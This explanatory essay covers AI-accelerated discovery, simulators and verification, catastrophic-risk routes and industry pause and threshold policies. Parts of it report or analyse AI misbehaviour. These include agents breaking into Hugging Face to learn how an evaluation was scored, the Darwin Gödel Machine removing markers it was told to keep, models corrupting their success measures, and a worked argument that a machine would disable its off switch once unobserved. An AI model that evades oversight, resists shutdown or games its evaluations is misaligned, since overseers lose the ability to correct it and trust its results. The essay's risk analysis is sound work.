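The clearest account of who did what is for the minimum spanning tree problem. The task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible cable between them. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) gave a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. In a statement that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the result.

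This algorithm is a real discovery, but it will save hardly anyone any money, because earlier methods were already so close to linear time that the difference is negligible on any real network. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that was provably as fast, up to a constant factor, as any other that works by comparing costs, although nobody could say how fast that was. A proof checker can confirm that a result is true but not that it is useful.

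Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much broader conclusion from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Changes to AI systems can be tested well on a small model that trains in five minutes, but they are much harder to test when their value appears only in a three-month training run.

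AI models do very well on set physics problems, but a new theory is harder to judge when nothing can definitely test it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), experts reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong and found that most of the errors were in the benchmarks. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on one set of physics questions rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. In late November, a physicist at Stanford University posted a paper, crediting GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to unite gravity with quantum theory. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that it solves none of the big problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s. Oppenheim has a rival theory, so other physicists may judge the paper more kindly. Either way, they will have to read it and argue about it, because no program can quickly determine whether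 it is right.

### Has the rate of discovery risen?

Famous results can mislead because people hear about the successes but not the problems that stayed unsolved. In a note for METR, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush (2026) looked instead for changes in the total number of public discoveries. They used AI agents to collect the data and warn that it probably still contains mistakes.

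By August the rise was sharpest in computer security, where a discovery is a flaw that an attacker could use.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
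| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Many of the new flaws are minor, but not all. In cURL, the number rated above low severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. AI is credited with finding a large share of the disclosed flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, but only 11 per cent of those in Firefox and about 1 per cent of those at Microsoft. Some of the rise may therefore come from people spending more on the search, with or without AI. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, while newly listed flaws grew by 45 per cent. Attacks can follow months or years after a disclosure, so the gap may close.

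Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but only modestly. AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists that year. Monthly submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a count of papers is a poor measure of discovery. James Brand (2026) found in June, in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than they did before language models.

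Seven records of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept improving at its usual rate, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because systems like TTT-Discover do so well on individual optimisation problems.

Part of the note is already out of date, because "modest" no longer describes the results in mathematics. OpenAI's October proof lowered the matrix multiplication exponent, one of the seven records, by about 29 times as much as people did between 1990 and 2024. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs also came after August.

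The order in which the fields sped up doesn't fit Socher's plan well. Two of the seven records measure how fast people can train small neural networks, which is AI research, and neither had clearly accelerated by the time security and mathematics had. If other fields were benefiting from skill at AI research, the gains should have appeared in AI research first. More likely, general models improve wherever answers are easy to check. Epoch AI similarly found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. But AI companies have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret, so public records may miss much of the progress in AI research.

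### In the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Juraj Gottweis and colleagues, 2025), ranks hypotheses in a tournament. Agents based on Gemini write hypotheses, criticise them and debate them in pairs. Other agents revise and combine the winners. The ranking therefore depends on a model's judgement, and people carry out the real test afterwards.

Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested the system's suggestions for treating liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs aimed at two of the three suggested kinds of target reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. This is useful evidence that the ideas were good, but results in lab-grown tissue may not hold in patients.

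José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA takes tails from different viruses. The group had needed about a decade, but that included the experiments that established the answer, and Penadés has acknowledged that separate parts of the idea were already in print.

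FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, gave its system Robin more of the work. The 2025 paper *Robin*, by Ali Ghareeb and colleagues, describes how the system read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. The laboratory's human researchers tested Robin's first list of drugs on cultured cells. Robin then analysed the results, suggested a follow-up experiment, and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment used in Japan. Ripasudil increased the cells' clearing activity, but nobody had tested it on patients with dry macular degeneration.

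Its successor Kosmos works on data that scientists have already collected. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code. For the 2025 paper *Kosmos*, Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues had independent scientists check statements from the system's reports. The scientists found about 79 per cent of the statements accurate overall, but only 58 per cent of those that combined several findings into an interpretation. These interpretations are the part that resembles discovery, and a laboratory that followed them all would waste many experiments.

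Automated laboratories remove some of the human work from testing. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells. The model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of production by 40 per cent. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The task suited a machine unusually well because the protein glows, which let an instrument score each mixture quickly.

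GALILEO, the drug-discovery system that Yang and colleagues present, has a harder goal. Robots make the peptides it designs, and people run further tests by hand to confirm what the automated measurements seem to show.

### Medicine and institutions

Drug design has been faster for several years, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company reached a candidate molecule in about 18 months, which is quick, but the results of a trial with 71 patients didn't appear until 2025, about four years later. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Only a larger and longer trial can establish whether the drug helps people live longer.

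Doctors can shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner than survival, but that measure may not predict survival. In the 1980s two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, so doctors expected them to save lives. A machine rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have chosen the same drugs. But in a trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

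Institutions are harder still, because nobody can run the same country twice. Socher worked on this problem in *The AI Economist* (2020), in which he, Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained an AI to set taxes in a simulated economy whose workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The AI's taxes improved a combined measure of equality and productivity by 16 per cent over a standard formula from economics.

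The gain occurred in a simulation whose workers could not emigrate, lobby or vote the government out, as actual taxpayers can. Somebody also had to decide how much productivity to give up for a gain in equality. People have argued about that for centuries, and a more accurate simulator would not settle it.

### How much does waiting limit a fast thinker?

Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which go on waiting for results that nobody can hurry. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take two years. Infinitely fast thinking therefore makes it at most five times as fast. In general, if *w* is the share of the time spent waiting and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes,

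speed-up = 1 ÷ [w + (1 − w) ÷ s].

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

Amdahl's law also applies here. If a fifth of the project's time is spent waiting, a machine that thinks 100 times as fast already gets nearly all the speedup possible from faster thinking. An intelligence explosion beyond that point would barely change the finishing date if it only made the machine faster.

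The best reply to this calculation is that better thinking can also reduce the waiting. Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight year-long experiments, run one after another. Instant thinking alone would cut the project to eight years. If better ideas also made half of the experiments unnecessary, it would take four years. If a simulator replaced two of the remaining four experiments, it would take two years, and running the last two side by side would cut that to one. The project would then be ten times as fast, even though each experiment still takes a year.

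The *TasteVal* results suggest that AI can choose experiments well, though only in AI research, where the experiments are programs.

The calculation also puts a limit on how soon one project can finish, not on how many can run at once. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If a machine could raise that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, though each would take as long as before.

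### Can anything that can be simulated be verified?

Socher's argument relies heavily on simulators. He assumes that whatever can be simulated can be verified. This is true in a narrow sense, since a simulation can always show whether a design works in the simulator, but whether it works in the real world depends on how accurate the simulator is for that design.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule passed this test in Google's data centres, but the conditions were favourable. The simulator used records of the same kind of work, and the new rule only changed which machine got which job. Inventions are more often valuable because they differ from everything in the records, and people have had the least chance to correct a simulator's errors on such designs. A strong search makes this problem worse because it tends to find designs that the simulator overrates.

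Small errors can matter a great deal in chemistry. How tightly a drug binds to its target depends exponentially on the binding energy. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than the energy of a typical hydrogen bond in water, changes the predicted binding strength about tenfold. Exact simulation would avoid such errors but usually takes too much computation. Describing 50 interacting quantum particles with two states each can take 2^50 numbers, about a million billion, and each additional particle doubles the total.

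When a simulation and a measurement are both wrong, each can seem to confirm the other, as happened at an automated laboratory in Berkeley. In 2023 its operators reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 that computer calculations had suggested. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, by Josh Leeman and colleagues, re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials was new. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, elements often share positions, and many of the supposed discoveries were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The software that interpreted the X-ray measurements was not reliable enough to detect this.

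People need experiments to find out what a simulator gets wrong. Once they know, they can correct it, and AI may help them do so faster. When Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero in 1911, its electrical resistance vanished. No theory explained this superconductivity until 1957, so a machine searching a simulator built on the physics of 1910 would not have found it, however long it searched.

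## Why might such a machine be a catastrophic risk?

A general invention machine could be useful because it would reach goals in ways nobody had thought of, and it could cause a catastrophe for much the same reason, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. People could give it a badly specified goal, or somebody could give it a harmful one. It could also improve faster than anyone can check or govern it, or give one company or state a lead that nobody else can overcome.

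*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three extreme outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster that killed millions would be none of these if the survivors could rebuild. Each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. If there are five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 59 per cent.

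### A badly specified goal

1. People give the machine a goal that leaves out something they care about.
2. The machine pursues that goal in the open world.
3. It plans far enough ahead that gathering resources and staying switched on would help.
4. It is capable enough to do both against human opposition.
5. People can't reverse the result.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates step 1 with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you can't reach her. The device doesn't understand English, so you set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

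Ruling out explosions doesn't solve the problem, because she might fall from a window and break her neck instead. The device also has a regret button and avoids futures in which you press it. In the story, a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button. The device gives a high score to futures in which you can't press the button, even though nobody designed it to attack its user.

The result depends on how strongly the device favours distance. Suppose a weak setting makes a future ten times as likely for every extra 20 metres, and a strong setting does so for every extra 10.

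| Outcome | Distance | Chance without the device | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 0 m | 99% | 47% | 0.01% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 40 m | 1% | 48% | 1% |
| An explosion throws her out | 100 m | One in a million | 5% | 99% |

Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." This conclusion is hard to avoid for a device that pushes towards the highest possible score, but it seems too strong for one that mostly chooses among likely outcomes.

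A language model would know that you wanted your mother alive. But Yudkowsky explained in a note added in 2024 that the story was about how much somebody has to build into what an AI aims for, not about what it could understand. An AI can understand what people want and still aim for something else, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its instructions had told it to keep.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on the argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. More computing power would help it play better, so it should try to get that too. An earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), describes such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless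 explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have good aims. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many intelligent agents will pursue certain intermediate aims because these help with a wide range of final goals. Two such aims are staying in existence and keeping the same final goal, since an agent is less likely to achieve its present goal if somebody changes it.

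A machine would not necessarily resist its operators, because trying to could lower its chance of success. Suppose a machine searching for a drug has an 80 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, but there is a 30 per cent chance that people will stop it first. Its overall chance is 56 per cent. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 80 per cent, unless people noticed the attempt and shut the machine down at once. If they would notice half the time, the attempt would lower the chance to 40 per cent. The attempt improves the machine's chance only if people would notice less than 30 per cent of the time. A machine that leaves its off switch alone while people can watch it closely might therefore disable it once they can't.

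The argument assumes that the machine has a goal that extends into the future, as Bostrom states, and that it chooses its actions by predicting how they will affect that goal. It also assumes that the machine knows about the off switch and can interfere with it. The antenna search has none of these properties, since it only compares wires and has no representation of the engineer. The argument also depends on what the goal is. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a goal of using as few resources as possible, which would limit a machine's growth. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

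Step 3 is the weakest, because nobody has shown that training produces systems with lasting goals of this kind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went well beyond their task to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is some evidence that agents will take unauthorised steps when these are useful. But they were apparently trying to do well in one evaluation. Omohundro also expected advanced systems to protect their measures of success from corruption, whereas today's systems have sometimes corrupted those measures themselves, so they don't yet fit his description very well.

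### A harmful goal from a user

Someone who wants to cause mass harm could get access to the machine, get past its safeguards and obtain a workable invention. If they then build and use it, society's defences might fail to contain the damage. A machine that does exactly what its user asks would make this problem worse, even though it would avoid the first one.

An attempt to cause harm is usually most likely to fail when someone has to build and use the invention. This can take materials, equipment, practice and accomplices, and each gives other people a chance to notice. The delays that would hold up a medicine would also hold up many weapons, but they give much less protection against harms carried out entirely through software. Anthropic also warns that automated organisations could run surveillance of whole populations, or influence operations that tailor manipulation to each individual.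 A government doing either would not need to hide from the police.

Filters can block dangerous requests, but a small failure rate matters when people can try repeatedly. If a filter stops 999 attempts in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so companies also have to detect and ban people who keep trying. Filters also work only where companies run them. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. This shows how long such a gap can last even at a company that takes the risk seriously, though it isn't evidence that any contractor misused the models.

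### Progress too fast to check

A third way to lose control begins when AI does so much of the research that people can't review it, and companies rely on AI to check AI. A fault in one model then passes unnoticed into the model it helps build. Later models make the fault worse, and by the time people discover it, they can no longer correct it.

The early steps have already partly happened. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In the company's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on its website. The reviewer is therefore useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

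Small risks add up over many generations of models. If each new model has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 generations is 64 per cent. Faster progress would fit those generations into less time. Lawmaking is slow by comparison. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, the rate Anthropic gave in June 2026, it will grow 64-fold while a legislature spends two years on a bill.

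The weakest step in the argument is the claim that faults would get worse instead of being found and corrected. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible. The rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, but the models might also be capable and well aligned enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. There is little evidence either way, because no model has yet built its successor alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference between what AI can do and what people can control a "capability–control gap", and warns that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards might have started with a wide margin. If self-improvement slows, people will also have more time to catch up.

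### A decisive lead

If self-improvement accelerates, a lead of a few months can keep growing. A company or state might then keep its advances from its rivals, turn them into military, economic or political power, and use that power before anybody can respond. This could happen even if the machine worked perfectly, and the catastrophe would be permanent if nobody could later remove the winner from power.

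The doubtful step is turning better software into that much power quickly enough. Weapons and factories take time to build, and a rival with nuclear weapons would be dangerous to attack even if its software were far behind. Current leads in AI are also small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Taking power at home might be easier than defeating a foreign state, because a ruler with capable AI would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

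Fear of losing such a race also makes the third route more likely, because a developer that stops to check its models risks falling behind one that doesn't.

### Can services replace an agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that people can automate AI research without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. Research consists of many tasks, and a separate AI service could do each one. One service might propose network designs, another prepare training data, and a third test the results. Each would do a limited job with limited time and computing power, deliver its result and stop. Together, the services could improve AI technology, including the services themselves, without any single system improving itself or having any plan for the future.

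Part of this has already happened. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini models by rewriting a kernel, with no goal beyond making the kernel faster. Drexler's argument is a strong objection to the idea that rapid self-improvement must produce a machine with aims of its own. Step 3 of the first route does not happen where developers follow the design.

It leaves open whether they will. Customers pay for agents because an agent needs less supervision than a set of separate tools, and somebody could use Drexler's services to build an agent. The Hugging Face incident also showed that a limited task doesn't guarantee limited methods. The other three routes hardly depend on a single agent. Services could supply a malicious user with inventions, speed up research beyond what people can check, or give one laboratory a large lead.

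### Is AI a normal technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products. Adoption takes longest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, because users and regulators demand evidence of safety first.

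On this view, a machine that took instructions as literally as the Outcome Pump would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. People can deny a capable system power by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and adding fail-safes, as engineers do with other machines. Against misuse, they prefer defences close to where the harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that would concentrate power and leave society relying on safeguards at a few companies.

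This argument is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with power, and it fits the slow progress of medicines through clinical trials. It is less convincing for AI research. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little over a year. An AI company can adopt its own models without persuading customers or redesigning factories, so slow adoption elsewhere may not slow self-improvement much.

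The point about small jobs also assumes that a system will behave the same way when the stakes are higher. That assumption is reasonable for a system that simply misunderstands instructions, but less safe for one whose best plan depends on whether people are likely to catch it, as in the off-switch example.

### The benefits

Those building such systems reply that avoiding them would also do terrible harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects great benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and says he entered the field hoping to speed up biomedical research. He argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build AI. He also thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use to do harm.

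If a disease kills a million people a year, a cure that arrives six weeks later comes too late for about 115,000 of them. But delaying an AI model by six weeks needn't delay a cure by as much, because clinical trials may be the slower part. Anthropic acknowledges that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Slower development could also bring most of the same benefits later, whereas a permanent catastrophe would lose them for good. The benefits are therefore a stronger reason to build AI at some point than to build it as fast as possible. Amodei draws much the same conclusion about speed, although his company earns its money from these systems.

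### Warning thresholds

Some AI companies have set thresholds meant to warn them when automated research is becoming dangerous. Cotra describes the version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July 2026. It is crossed if capabilities are improving, or look set to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

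Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below that threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a useful threshold has to be crossed before the risk becomes high. In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

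By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. The dispute is partly about measurement, since METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval that extends well above and below two. A company could therefore cross the threshold months before anyone agreed that it had.

Companies also set different thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 put its most serious one at full automation of AI research. One sign of this would be a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A twofold speed-up would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

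Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. In the autumn METR saw much more evidence, but Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive information.

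### Pauses and delays

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. It argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. For a joint pause, laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what starts and ends it. Verification is the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips have many other uses. A developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for weapons, but these took decades.

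In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay is less favorable to pausing than the June statement, but the two don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic had promised to pause only if others did. Amodei wants development to slow down instead. One of the legal principles he proposes is that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This is meant to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

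Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates. The figures for waiting periods assume the rule stays in force while AI research becomes automated.

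| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

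The training delay has such a small effect because researchers can still use their existing models to find better algorithms, which then improve the next training run. A waiting period slows the feedback loop directly, because it keeps the newest model out of the research that produces its successor. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low, and the figures for waiting periods are highly uncertain. A delay can also be worth more than the time it adds if the company uses it to fix its security.

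Lifland welcomes these steps but thinks they fall far short. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and says little about needing other countries to slow down too. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. If China were determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.
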